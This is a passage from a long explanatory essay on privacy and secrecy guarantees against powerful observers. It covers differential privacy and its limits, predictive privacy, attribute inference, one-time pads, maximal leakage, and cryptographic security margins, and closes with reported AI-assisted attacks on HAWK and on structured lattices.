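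Identical records are rare, so Ghosh and Kleinberg also ask what happens when the connections are weaker. They use a matrix to record how strongly each person's data can influence beliefs about each other person. If the influences on each person add up to at most 1 − δ, an observer's odds about anyone change by a factor of at most e^(2ε/δ). With δ = 0.1, keeping that factor to 2.72 requires ε = 0.05, which means 20 times as much noise in the hospital's count. If the influences can add up to more than 1, there may be no limit that holds for databases of every size.

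They also looked for the procedures that do worst under a given ε when records are positively correlated. One such procedure adds Laplace noise to a sum, as the hospital did. An observer with ordinary beliefs can therefore exploit family ties even when the release is ordinary too.

Publishers can address this by stating which observer beliefs they want to guard against. In the Pufferfish framework, they choose a set of possible prior beliefs and a list of secrets, then limit how much a release can change the odds that any observer with beliefs in the set assigns to those secrets. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the observer, but they are now explicit. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) also shows that such guarantees can collapse when a publisher makes several releases, whereas under differential privacy the privacy losses only add up.

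Differential privacy limits what a randomised procedure reveals about its input, so it does not protect text that people publish themselves, such as a forum comment that readers see exactly as the writer typed it. To achieve ε = 1 for each comment, a site would have to randomise the text so that any published result was at most 2.72 times as likely to come from one possible comment as from any other, and readers would then learn little of what the writer had said.

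AI developers can train a model with differential privacy, which limits how much the model depends on any one record. How well this protects a writer depends on what counts as a record. Dwork and Naor note that the bound for a group of c records is e^(cε). If each comment is a record and ε is 1, the bound for someone with 500 comments is e⁵⁰⁰, which is no protection in practice. Models also recognise these writers best. A developer could instead count everything by one person as a single record, but this would require more noise or make the model less capable. Even then, the guarantee would cover only what the model had learned from the old comments, not what it infers from the next one.

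### Is a correct prediction a leak?

Differential privacy treats a conclusion about someone as a leak only to the extent that it depends on that person's own record. People disagree about whether this is the right baseline, and the disagreement became public over the 2020 US census, whose figures the Census Bureau planned to protect with differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues, who had studied the effects on redistricting, objected among other things that the new figures might not protect privacy. They had predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from surnames, addresses and census data on who lives where. The predictions were about as accurate with the differentially private figures as with the old ones.

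Ten specialists in privacy and cryptography, including Bun and Desfontaines, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that this was how the method was supposed to work. They compare the race predictions to the case of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Before he was born, medical researchers had established that smoking causes cancer. Bun and colleagues argue that this research cannot have violated his privacy by making his raised risk predictable, and that to say otherwise is "to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that a voter's predicted race would change if the voter moved across the country or took another name, and conclude that the prediction describes a pattern in the population and not the individual.

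Others reach the same view from theory. Bassily, Groce and colleagues (2013), in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, find it counter-intuitive to call something a privacy violation if it occurs whether or not the person takes part in the study. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), on the 2020 census, rejects comparing beliefs before and after a release because that comparison counts all general knowledge as a privacy violation. This is a strong argument against making Dalenius's goal a rule for publishers, because they could then publish nothing worth knowing about the groups people belong to.

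The same reasoning lets testers check claims about leaks. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) examined attacks that use a trained model to infer a sensitive fact about people in its training data. Statisticians have long used a similar method, imputation, to fill gaps in records. They predict the missing value from the values present and from patterns in other records. Jayaraman and Evans asked whether the attacks revealed more than imputation does without the model.

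In one experiment, they trained a model on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. The observer knew everything in 10,000 of these records except ethnicity, and had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were. The observer also had a separate sample of complete records to learn from. This is the share of the 100 picks that were correct:

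| Size of the observer's sample | Imputation, no model | Can query the model | Can inspect the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

For the observer with 5,000 records, the model added almost nothing. Jayaraman and Evans found that earlier attacks, which had assumed a well-informed observer like this one, revealed nothing that imputation could not. In three out of four comparisons, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. For the observer with 50 records, imputation was no better than picking patients at random, but access to the model's internals raised the share of correct picks to half.

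This observer had learned from the model about Texas patients in general, not about the individuals in the training data. The attack worked equally well on patients who had not been in the data. The researchers removed the records of the roughly 39 patients whom the model exposed most and retrained it, but about 23 of them were still exposed. Training with a slightly relaxed form of differential privacy at ε = 1 reduced the model's accuracy at its intended task from 46% to 30% but hardly affected the attack. The observer with 50 records still got up to 52% of its picks right.

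None of this was a leak if a leak must come from the person's own record. Jayaraman and Evans agree that a model poses no extra risk when the underlying patterns are public, but point out that often they are not. They also say that for someone harmed by such an inference, it doesn't matter whether it came from their own record or from a pattern. Withholding the record would protect a patient only from the first kind of inference.

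### The case for counting predictions

Ghosh and Kleinberg use Dalenius's comparison as a measure they call inferential privacy, which is the largest factor by which a release can change the odds between any two values of a person's data. It counts a change in belief about Athena in full, even if the evidence came from Adina. They argue that differential privacy by design leaves out such losses. A genetic database, for instance, affects a woman's privacy through her siblings' records as well as her own. They measure this loss without claiming that every change of belief wrongs somebody.

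The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues in *Predictive privacy* (2021) that predicting sensitive information about a person from many other people's data is a moral violation if it is done against that person's will or without their knowledge, and if it leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. One example is a retailer that works out from purchases which customers are pregnant. The prediction does not have to be correct. A model might give a 60% probability that a customer will fall ill, and the company then treats that customer as a future patient. Mühlhoff calls this step the prediction gap and objects to it even when the estimate is reasonable.

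Under the condition about decisions, the finding that smoking causes cancer is harmless until somebody uses it against a smoker, and Mühlhoff counts that finding as beneficial knowledge. In a later blog post, *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff quotes the definition without the condition. Any unwelcome guess about a sensitive matter would then be a violation if it draws on what is known about other people. That rule is too broad to be workable, since people make such guesses all the time.

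In the same post, Mühlhoff calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists", arguing that people share data more freely when told that it cannot expose them, and that companies then use it to train models that expose others. Reassurance plausibly has this effect, but the post offers no measurements. The census case suggests the more modest conclusion that differential privacy neither created nor removed the ability to predict race, since predictions were as accurate with the old figures as with the new ones.

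Only 5.8% of published privacy work deals with the indirect inference of personal attributes, according to *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy involves more than what models memorise.

### A predictor that needs almost no output

Both sides become harder to apply as predictors improve. Imagine a model that an insurer uses to estimate whether a woman called Anna has a certain illness, which affects 2% of the population. The developer trained it entirely on other people. From her age and postcode, the model puts the probability at 60%. It then reads one bland comment she has posted, about being tired after a walk, and raises it to 65%. Assume that without the model the insurer could make nothing of her age, postcode or comment. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what one removes for comparison:

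| What is missing in the comparison | Belief without it | Belief with it | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's record in the training data (there was none) | 65% | 65% | ×1 |
| Anna's comment | 60% | 65% | ×1.24 |
| The model | 2% | 65% | ×91 |

Someone who asks only whether Anna's record contributed to the model will find no leak, even if the next version reaches 99%. That answers the developer's question of whether to accept Anna's record, but not Anna's question of whether it is safe to post.

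For her, the relevant "own data" is the comment. The argument from the census works less well here, because an input can be harmful even if the prediction changes with it. The guess that placed the hook-turn writer in Melbourne also rested on a general pattern and would have changed with the comment, but the comment still revealed the writer's location. A boundary around what people publish has to account for such inferences, even when every pattern behind them is public knowledge.

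Counting them still gives Anna little comfort. Her comment changed the odds by a factor of only 1.24, well within the 2.72 that ε = 1 would allow. If the model could reach 65% from her age and postcode alone, even a perfectly kept boundary around her comments would not prevent that inference. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) defends using such ratios when a data holder is deciding whether to release something, because a negligible change means negligible additional risk. That is correct for the release decision, but a small change can still leave the observer almost certain, as with the blogger's best-informed reader.

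Ghosh and Kleinberg's inferential privacy runs into the same difficulty if the output is Anna's comment and the observer already has the model. It gives a different result if the output is the model itself. Releasing the model changed the insurer's odds by a factor of 91, and inferential privacy, unlike differential privacy, attributes all of that change to the release. The developer would then be responsible for a disclosure about someone whose data it never held. Bassily and colleagues' framework lets the designer write such choices into the definition by specifying which data to remove for the comparison. One of their examples removes the data of every pupil in a school instead of one pupil's. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also point out that a social network member's participation may lead two friends to connect with each other, so deleting the member's own record doesn't delete every trace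 of that participation.

Mühlhoff's standard is the only one of these that leads to the same conclusion in every row of the table. If the insurer raises Anna's premium because of the estimate, without her knowledge, it violates her predictive privacy, whether or not she posted a comment. But the standard does not limit what outputs reveal, so Anna cannot comply with it by writing more carefully, and a publisher cannot certify that a table meets it. In a second article, *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) therefore argues that data protection law should regulate "prediction power", the advantage that companies gain over society by being able to make such predictions. This kind of rule has to bind the insurer and the developer, because Anna has almost nothing left to withhold.

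## Which guarantees hold whatever the observer's power?

Encryption can meet Dalenius's goal, though useful statistics cannot. One form of encryption, the *one-time pad*, meets it exactly and is the best counterexample to the thesis that one can certify a boundary only against a modelled observer.

### The one-time pad

In a one-time pad, a sender and a receiver share a random key that is as long as the message and use it only once. The sender XORs each bit of the message with one bit of the key, and the receiver XORs the result with the same key to get the message back. In the earlier coin example, the bit B was a one-bit message encrypted this way, with the toss A as the key.

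For any message m and any ciphertext c (the encrypted message), exactly one key turns m into c. If the key has n bits and every key is equally likely, then

P(c | m) = 2⁻ⁿ for every m and every c.

Since this probability is the same for every message, seeing c leaves the observer's beliefs about m exactly as they were.

The method also works with letters, where each letter of the key shifts one letter of the message along the alphabet. Suppose an observer intercepts six encrypted letters and tries all 308,915,776 possible keys. This produces every six-letter string exactly once, including ATTACK and RETIRE, so the observer ends up with a list they could have written without the ciphertext.

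In the lecture notes *Theoretical Security*, Pommerening describes Claude Shannon's theory of encryption as measuring how much information about the message remains in the ciphertext, however hard it is to extract. With the one-time pad, none remains. This guarantee holds however powerful the observer's computers are, so the thesis is wrong about computing power. But the proof still makes assumptions about what the observer sees and knows.

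Perfect secrecy assumes that the key is random. In a system with equal numbers of keys, messages and ciphertexts, secrecy is perfect only if every key is equally likely and exactly one key links each message to each ciphertext, according to *Shannon's Characterization of Perfect Secrecy*, a university course page. If a faulty generator produces key bits that are 1 60% of the time, an observer who had no idea about a message bit can guess it from the ciphertext with 60% accuracy.

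The proof also assumes that nobody reuses the key. If the sender encrypts m₁ and m₂ with the same key k, an observer can XOR the two ciphertexts:

(m₁ XOR k) XOR (m₂ XOR k) = m₁ XOR m₂.

Because the key has cancelled out, an observer who guesses that the first message begins with "Dear Sir" can calculate how the second would have to begin. If the result reads like English, the guess was probably right, and the observer can guess the next words. A language model should be good at this, since it can rank possible continuations by likelihood.

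The observer must never see the key either, even years later, because an observer who stored the ciphertext could then decrypt it with the key. The observer can know a lot about the message without weakening the guarantee.

Finally, the ciphertext has to be the only output. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with one-time tapes, using a Bell Telephone device to mix the message with the key. While testing one of these mixers, a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped. By examining the spikes, the researcher could read the original message without breaking the cipher, because the machine had an output that the proof did not include.

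Message length is a more ordinary example. The proof applies only to messages of equal length, so if a sender encrypts "yes" or "no" without padding, the number of letters reveals the answer. Even if the sender and receiver protect their key, they can't be sure they have listed everything their equipment emits.

### Maximal leakage

A key as long as the message is rarely practical, and many outputs, such as a password checker's reply, have to reveal something. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) therefore defines *maximal leakage*, a measure for partial leaks that assumes as little as possible about the observer.

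Issa and colleagues give the example of SSH, a program for typing commands on a distant computer over an encrypted connection. SSH sends each keystroke as soon as the user types it, so an eavesdropper can see the delays between keystrokes. These delays depend on which keys the user presses. For example, people type "ka" faster than "9k". Issa and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used such delays to cut the number of passwords an attacker had to try by a factor of at least 250.

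They describe the leak as a guessing game. The system has a secret X, here the timing of the keystrokes, and produces an output Y, the timing of the packets. The observer wants to guess a target U, which can be anything related to the secret, such as the password. The designer doesn't know what the target is. The observer guesses once without the output and once with it, and maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest possible improvement:

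L(X → Y) = log₂ of the maximum, over all targets U, of (chance of guessing U with Y / chance of guessing U without Y).

There are infinitely many possible targets, but Issa and colleagues prove that the maximum has a simple formula:

L(X → Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x).

For each output y, the designer takes the highest probability of y under any possible secret, then adds these probabilities over all outputs. The formula does not use the probabilities of the secrets, so the designer needs to know only which secrets are possible.

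The proof that no target can exceed this limit is short. An observer who sees y should name the value u with the highest joint probability P(u, y). Because the target is related to the output only through the secret,

P(u, y) = Σ_x P(u, x) P(y | x).

Let m(y) be the largest of the probabilities P(y | x). Replacing each P(y | x) with m(y) can only increase the sum, so P(u, y) is at most m(y) P(u). Adding up over all outputs gives

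chance with the output ≤ Σ_y m(y) × chance without it.

Some target always reaches this limit, though it may not be the one the designer considered. Suppose a door log shows only whether a visitor was Dana, and the visitor is equally likely to be any of four people. Without the log, an observer who wants to know whether it was Dana would be right 75% of the time by always answering "no". With the log, they would be right 100% of the time, an improvement by a factor of 1.33. An observer who wants to know who the visitor was improves from 25% to 50%, since they are right whenever it was Dana and a third of the time otherwise. This is an improvement by a factor of 2, the limit for a log with two possible entries.

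Maximal leakage is never smaller than Shannon's mutual information and can be much larger. In an example from Issa and colleagues, applied here to a random 128-bit key, one program prints the whole key if its last three bits are 0 and otherwise prints "1", while another always prints the first 17 bits. The mutual information is about 16.2 bits for the first program and 17 for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But the first reveals the whole key one time in eight, while an observer of the second has a 1 in 2¹¹¹ chance of guessing the key. Maximal leakage is about 125 bits for the first program and 17 for the second, which correctly ranks the first as less safe.

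The one-time pad has maximal leakage of 0, because each of its 2ⁿ ciphertexts has probability 2⁻ⁿ whatever the message is, and these probabilities add up to 1. If the message has 1,000 bits and the key has only 600, the sender can encrypt 600 bits and send the other 400 openly, which leaks 400 bits. Issa and colleagues prove that, for long messages, no scheme can do essentially better if the receiver must always recover the message exactly. Methods that stretch a short key can hide more, but only from observers with limited computing power.

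### Eight possible outputs

The formula is easiest to use when the output is a fixed function of the secret. Suppose an insurer's website reads a customer's whole medical file and displays one of eight price bands. For each band, some file produces it with certainty, so the sum is 8 and the maximal leakage is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Seeing the band multiplies the chance of correctly guessing anything in the file by at most 8.

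What this means for the customer depends on how much the observer already knows:

| Chance before seeing the band | Highest possible chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% |

In the first row, suppose the customer has one of 1,000 equally likely diagnoses, and the diagnosis alone determines the band. The observer can guess only one diagnosis per band, so however clever they are, they will be right for only eight of the 1,000.

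In the second row, the observer has already narrowed the diagnosis down to ten possibilities. If these ten are spread over all eight bands, the same strategy is right for eight of them. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the limit would be 400%, which rules nothing out. If everyone with a certain illness is in one band and everyone else is in the others, the band shows whether a person has the illness.

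A limit of 3 bits therefore protects a long password well but a diagnosis poorly. The designer controls only the factor of 8. The chance of guessing correctly before seeing the band depends on the observer, and a model that has read the customer's posts may start with the chance in the second row when the designer assumed the one in the first.

The factors also multiply when a system gives several different outputs. Ten outputs with eight possible values each can multiply a chance by up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

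### Other goals and more guesses

The limit does not depend on the observer's goal, because the proof separates out the factor Σ m(y) before using any property of the target. Issa and colleagues show that the same separation occurs when they change the setup.

The average improvement stays within the limit even if the observer chooses what to guess after seeing the output, for instance the diagnosis in one price band and the customer's age in another. The limit also holds if near misses count as successes, as they would for someone who needs to know only roughly where a person lives.

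An observer may also get several guesses, as on a login page that locks the account after 20 failures. With 20 guesses at 1,000 equally likely diagnoses, the observer succeeds 2% of the time without the price band and at most 16% of the time with it. More guesses raise both figures, but their ratio is still at most 8.

An observer may value some successes more than others, as when a spy cares most about detecting contact between two particular people. Issa and colleagues let the observer assign any non-negative value to each combination of guess and truth, and the expected gain still rises by at most the same factor. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022) prove a similar result in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* for gains that depend on the probability the observer gave to the truth.

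The limit also holds when other people help the observer, because processing an output can't increase its maximal leakage. V-information, by contrast, rose when a third party computed an XOR. If a designer has shown that an output leaks at most 3 bits, that bound holds whichever AI models read it.

### Background knowledge that bypasses the secret

The guarantee holds even if the observer has background knowledge that the designer did not know about, as long as that knowledge would not help someone who already knew the secret predict the output.

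In the two-coin example, the condition fails because the toss A affects B = A XOR S directly and not through S. The maximal leakage from the secret S to B is 0, yet an observer who knows A can work out S from B.

The designer can repair this by counting A as part of the secret. The output B is then a fixed function of the pair (A, S) with two possible values, so its maximal leakage is 1 bit. One bit of leakage allows an observer's chance of guessing correctly to double, as happens when someone who knows A goes from a 50% chance of guessing S to certainty. In general, X should include everything that influences the output and might be known to an observer. For a chatbot, X could include its hidden instructions and the documents it has looked up as well as the user's messages.

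With this precaution, the limit holds even for the note in Dwork and Naor's impossibility proof. The hospital's two yes-or-no answers had four possible combinations, so if X is the whole database, they can raise the chance of any correct guess by at most a factor of 4. The observer with the note went from a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the patient's blood group to certainty, an increase of exactly a factor of 4. This does not contradict the theorem, because a release useful enough for the theorem to apply has so many possible values that the limit no longer protects the secret.

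### Rare outputs that reveal everything

Maximal leakage averages over outputs, so it can be small even if one output is disastrous. Suppose a device sounds an alarm if a patient has a disease that affects one person in a million, and otherwise stays silent. The device has two possible outputs, so its maximal leakage is at most 1 bit. But when the alarm sounds, everyone who hears it learns that the patient has the disease.

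Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure the leak from each output separately:

leak from y = log₂ of the maximum, over x, of P(x | y) / P(x).

This is the largest factor by which seeing that particular output can raise the chance of guessing anything about the secret. For the alarm, it is a million.

They compare two systems, each with three equally likely secrets and three outputs. In the first, secret 1 always gives output A, secret 2 gives A or B with equal probability, and secret 3 gives B or C with equal probability. In the second, each secret gives its own matching output two thirds of the time and each of the other outputs one sixth of the time. Both have a maximal leakage of 1 bit, but the separate outputs differ:

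| System and output | How often it appears | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| First system, A | 1/2 | 2 |
| First system, B | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| First system, C | 1/6 | 3 |
| Second system, any output | 1/3 each | 2 |

The average factor is 2 in both systems, but output C in the first reveals that the secret is 3, while the observer of the second never has more than a two-thirds chance of guessing correctly. The main definition used by Issa and colleagues allows rare outputs that reveal far more than the average. They also consider a measure based on the worst single output, which they recommend for uses such as medical data.

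A designer might require only that 99% of outputs stay below a limit. Saeidian and colleagues show that later processing can break this guarantee. Suppose the limit is a factor of 100, and one output with a factor of 1,000 appears 1% of the time. Merging it with an equally common harmless output produces an output that has a factor of at least 500 and appears 2% of the time. The researchers propose a stricter guarantee that accounts for all later processing.

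Unlike maximal leakage, the pointwise measure also requires an assumption about P(x), the probability of each secret before the output is seen. To a stranger, the alarm raises the chance of disease by a factor of a million, but to a doctor who already thought the disease 10% likely, the factor is only 10. Saeidian and colleagues reply that such probabilities are often public or can be estimated, as when a population map shows where people are likely to live. These estimates work for an observer who knows only what the general public knows, but not for one with unusual knowledge about a particular person.

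A designer could instead require a limit that holds for every output and every set of prior probabilities. Issa and colleagues prove that this requirement is the same as local differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any output can differ between any two secrets. The eight price bands cannot meet it with any finite limit, because some files never produce certain bands.

### Why free text has no certificate

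If a system is too complicated to analyse, its designer might try to estimate maximal leakage from examples of secrets and outputs. The number of examples needed depends on θ, the probability of the rarest secret that can occur. Issa and colleagues show that, for a system with |Y| possible outputs, it grows at least in proportion to

|Y| / (θ log |Y|).

As θ approaches 0, this number grows without bound. Every possible secret counts fully in the formula for maximal leakage, however rare. A secret that occurs once in a billion runs might produce an output that no other secret produces, and a tester who has seen only a million runs has probably missed it.

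Testers who only want to avoid underestimating the leak need fewer examples. With a million equally likely secrets, 1,000 possible outputs and an allowed error of 1 bit, about a trillion examples are enough to estimate the leak with 99% confidence, by Issa and colleagues' formulas. About 1.5 billion are enough to be equally confident that the estimate is not too low. Both numbers grow without bound as θ approaches 0.

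For a language model that reads and writes free text, nobody can state a useful θ, because most long prompts occur only once and there is always a rarer one. Counting outputs does not help either. If a model can choose freely among 50,000 words, a single word can raise an observer's chance by a factor of up to 50,000, and for a paragraph the factor is so large that the limit is useless. Neither counting nor sampling can therefore rule out that a given paragraph leaks much, though this does not show that it does.

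Designers can still get a guarantee if they don't allow free text across the boundary. An assistant with access to a medical file might be allowed to answer outsiders only with one of eight fixed sentences, sent at a fixed time. Even if the assistant chose its answers to leak a secret, each answer could multiply an observer's chance of guessing it by at most 8.

The same approach works for timing, where designers often add random delays instead. Issa and colleagues compare two ways to disguise keystrokes in SSH. One holds each packet for a random time. The other collects packets and releases them together at fixed intervals of τ seconds, with at most m packets per release. The second method leaks

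log₂(m + 1) / τ bits per second,

because an observer learns only how many packets came out each time.

Suppose someone types five keys a second and accepts an average delay of a fifth of a second. Under Issa and colleagues' model of typing, random delays leak about 14 bits per second, and collecting packets to release together leaks about 11. If the system releases packets only every ten seconds, with at most 99 at a time, the leak falls to 0.66 bits per second, but the average delay rises to five seconds, which few people would accept. If the system also adds dummy packets so that every release has the same size, the leak is 0, provided the typist never exceeds that size. An eavesdropper who watches the same person type the same password many times can also average out random delays.

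### When the strongest observer is not enough

Protecting against the strongest observer a designer can imagine does not always protect against weaker ones, though designers often assume it does. It does for maximal leakage, because a weaker observer can do no more than a stronger one who ignores part of the output. Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, found an exception when secrecy rules change over time, for instance because users leave. Their definition of security requires that an observer learn only what the current rules allow. A program can meet this requirement for an observer with perfect memory and violate it for one who forgets.

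Ahmadian and Balliu, in *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, explain the result with a streaming service. Alice watches a film while subscribed, and the service lets her watch it again after her subscription ends. If she remembers the film perfectly, she learns nothing new from the second showing, so the program passes. If she has forgotten it, she learns its contents again when the rules forbid it, so the program fails. The blogger's best-informed reader also looked harmless because that reader learned nothing new.

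Askarov and Chong's solution is to require security against observers with every kind of memory. Ahmadian and Balliu object that this can be too strict when only one kind is realistic. They also think some of the rule changes make no sense for an observer who remembers everything. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob both allow Eve to know their salaries, and a program shows her the average. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Eve Bob's salary. If the average was 50,000 and Bob earns 45,000, Eve can calculate that Alice earns 55,000. The program still passes Askarov and Chong's test for a perfect memory, because the test allows Eve to combine what she already knew with what the rules now permit.

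Ahmadian and Balliu would reject Alice's rule change as inconsistent, because Eve already knows something about the salary that Alice wants to protect. They prove that if a program never makes inconsistent changes and is secure against an observer with perfect memory, it is also secure against observers who remember only a limited number of outputs or who forget everything when the rules change.

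This restores the usual order, but a system then cannot formally withdraw anything an observer has already learned. A company may still want to block former employees from its files, even if they have read the files and kept copies. Ahmadian and Balliu recommend the forgetful observer for such cases. Former employees do not really forget, but this observer fits a rule about what the company may show them from now on.

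### Guarantees compared

A designer may be uncertain about an observer's computing power, background knowledge or goal, and about which outputs the observer can see. In the table below, "yes" means a guarantee holds without any assumption about that unknown. Several guarantees hold for unlimited computing power and for any goal, so a designer does not always have to predict how capable future AI models will be. None of them covers an output the designer did not account for.

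| Guarantee | Any computing power? | Any background knowledge? | Any goal? | Unlisted outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Yes | Yes, unless it concerns the key | Yes | No |
| Noninterference | Yes | Yes, but public data may still give the secret away | Yes | No |
| Maximal leakage | Yes | Only if it is related to the output through the secret alone; limits the factor, not the final chance | Yes | No |
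| Pointwise maximal leakage | Yes | No, it assumes prior probabilities | Yes | No |
| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes, for the effect of one person's record | Yes | No |
| V-information | No, only the methods in V | No, only what the rules in V contain | No, only the chosen secret | No |
| Encryption that rests on a hard problem | No, only while the problem stays hard | Yes, unless it concerns the key | Yes | No |

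## How does cryptography plan for observers that grow stronger?

Most encryption in use depends on some problem being hard to solve. A one-time pad needs a key as long as the message, so browsers and phones use short keys. An observer with unlimited computing power could find a short key by trying them all. Cryptographers plan for an observer whose power is limited but growing. They name a problem they believe is hard, prove that breaking the scheme would solve it, choose keys long enough to leave a safety margin, and replace the scheme when their estimate of the observer's power changes.

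### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers call this kind of proof a reduction. Take a one-time pad, but replace its long random key with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The hard problem is to tell that output from a truly random string. Suppose an observer can choose two messages, see one of them encrypted, and say which it was with probability 1/2 + a. Anyone who has a string r and wants to know where it came from could then use this observer:

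1. Toss a coin to pick one of the two messages.
2. XOR the message with r and show the observer the result.
3. Answer "generator" if the observer names the right message, and "random" otherwise.

If r is truly random, the encryption is a one-time pad, and the observer is right exactly half the time. If r came from the generator, the observer is right with probability 1/2 + a. The procedure therefore detects the generator with an advantage of a, and it takes hardly more computation than the observer does. So if nobody with a given amount of computation can detect the generator with an advantage above one in a billion, nobody with about the same amount can break the encryption with an advantage above one in a billion.

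This covers every method within the budget, including methods nobody has thought of yet. But the proof doesn't show that the hard problem is hard. The evidence for that is mostly people's failed attempts to solve it. According to security researcher Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), RSA, the first fully practical public-key scheme, dates from 1978 and probably rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which mathematicians have studied for about 350 years.

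A valid proof can also start from a doubtful assumption. Many newer schemes use a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which asks for the solution to a set of simultaneous equations when each contains a small random error. A 2012 proof by Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev about ring-LWE, a more structured version, assumes that certain problems about ideal lattices are hard in the worst case. Ideal lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In June 2026, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein objected on the cr.yp.to blog that attacks have weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now advocate relying on them. If Bernstein is right, the proof still holds but gives little assurance about ring-LWE.

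### What a margin buys

A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ᵏ operations, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work. Suppose an attacker can test a trillion keys per second and later becomes 2³⁰ times faster, a gain of roughly a billion:

| Security | Time to try every key | Time after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 38,000 years | 19 minutes |
| 110 bits | 41 trillion years | 38,000 years |

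Making a key 30 bits longer exactly offsets 30 doublings of attackers' speed. If their speed doubled every two years, the extra bits would cover 60 years of growth, and the longer key would add almost no work for its user.

A better algorithm can remove such a margin at once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, on HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site unrelated to the forum Hacker News, gives Anthropic's estimates of the attacker's work:

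| Version | Before | After | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 106 |

If hardware speed doubled every two years, it would have taken 84 years to remove 42 bits of security from HAWK-512. The model developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. The two larger versions are still impractical to attack, but restoring their strength would require keys twice the size, which CyberScoop reports would remove much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, although Anthropic had told them about the attack in June.

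Researchers had been able to try to break the HAWK signature scheme since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. Years of failed attacks are weaker evidence of security when a new kind of attacker arrives.

Nobody can say how many bits would protect against the next discovery, so designers also use other precautions. One is a hybrid, which combines two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 5% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, however, because the same AI model can work on breaking both. Another precaution is *crypto agility*, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations.

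### Messages recorded now and decrypted later

Agility protects only messages sent after the replacement. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and wait for a better computer or algorithm. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already doing this, in an advisory quoted by *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). The designer should therefore plan for the strongest observer who will hold a copy while the secret still matters. A hybrid can help because both schemes already protect the message when the eavesdropper records it.

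If an organisation needs m years to replace a scheme, and the last messages sent under it must stay secret for s years, the scheme has to stay secure for m + s years. The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas Bellovin isn't worried that someone might read an Amazon purchase history in 75 years. These two kinds of data need protection from very different observers, even if they are encrypted the same way.

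Replacing signature schemes is less urgent than replacing encryption schemes, because a forger needs a working attack while people still accept the signature, whereas an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says new encryption schemes have spread faster than new signature schemes because of the threat of future decryption.

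Replacing an algorithm also takes a long time. Bellovin recounts that in 2005 the NSA urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves, a more efficient kind of public-key cryptography. Ten years later, it advised those still using RSA to save their money for *post-quantum* schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers. NIST published the first standards for these in 2024.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, sets out NIST's timetable for retiring the older schemes. It deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallows them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). If someone used one of these schemes in 2035 to send a secret that must be kept for 75 years, the scheme would have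 to withstand every attacker until 2110.

### The lattice results of 30 November 2026

Two of the new standards are ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Most browsers and web servers already support ML-KEM. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the standards efficient. The best practical attacks do not use this pattern, and designers estimated the standards' strength as if it did not help an attacker.

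On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that does exploit the pattern. It runs on a quantum computer and solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n).

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of cryptographers. Anthropic had given several of them the results two weeks earlier.

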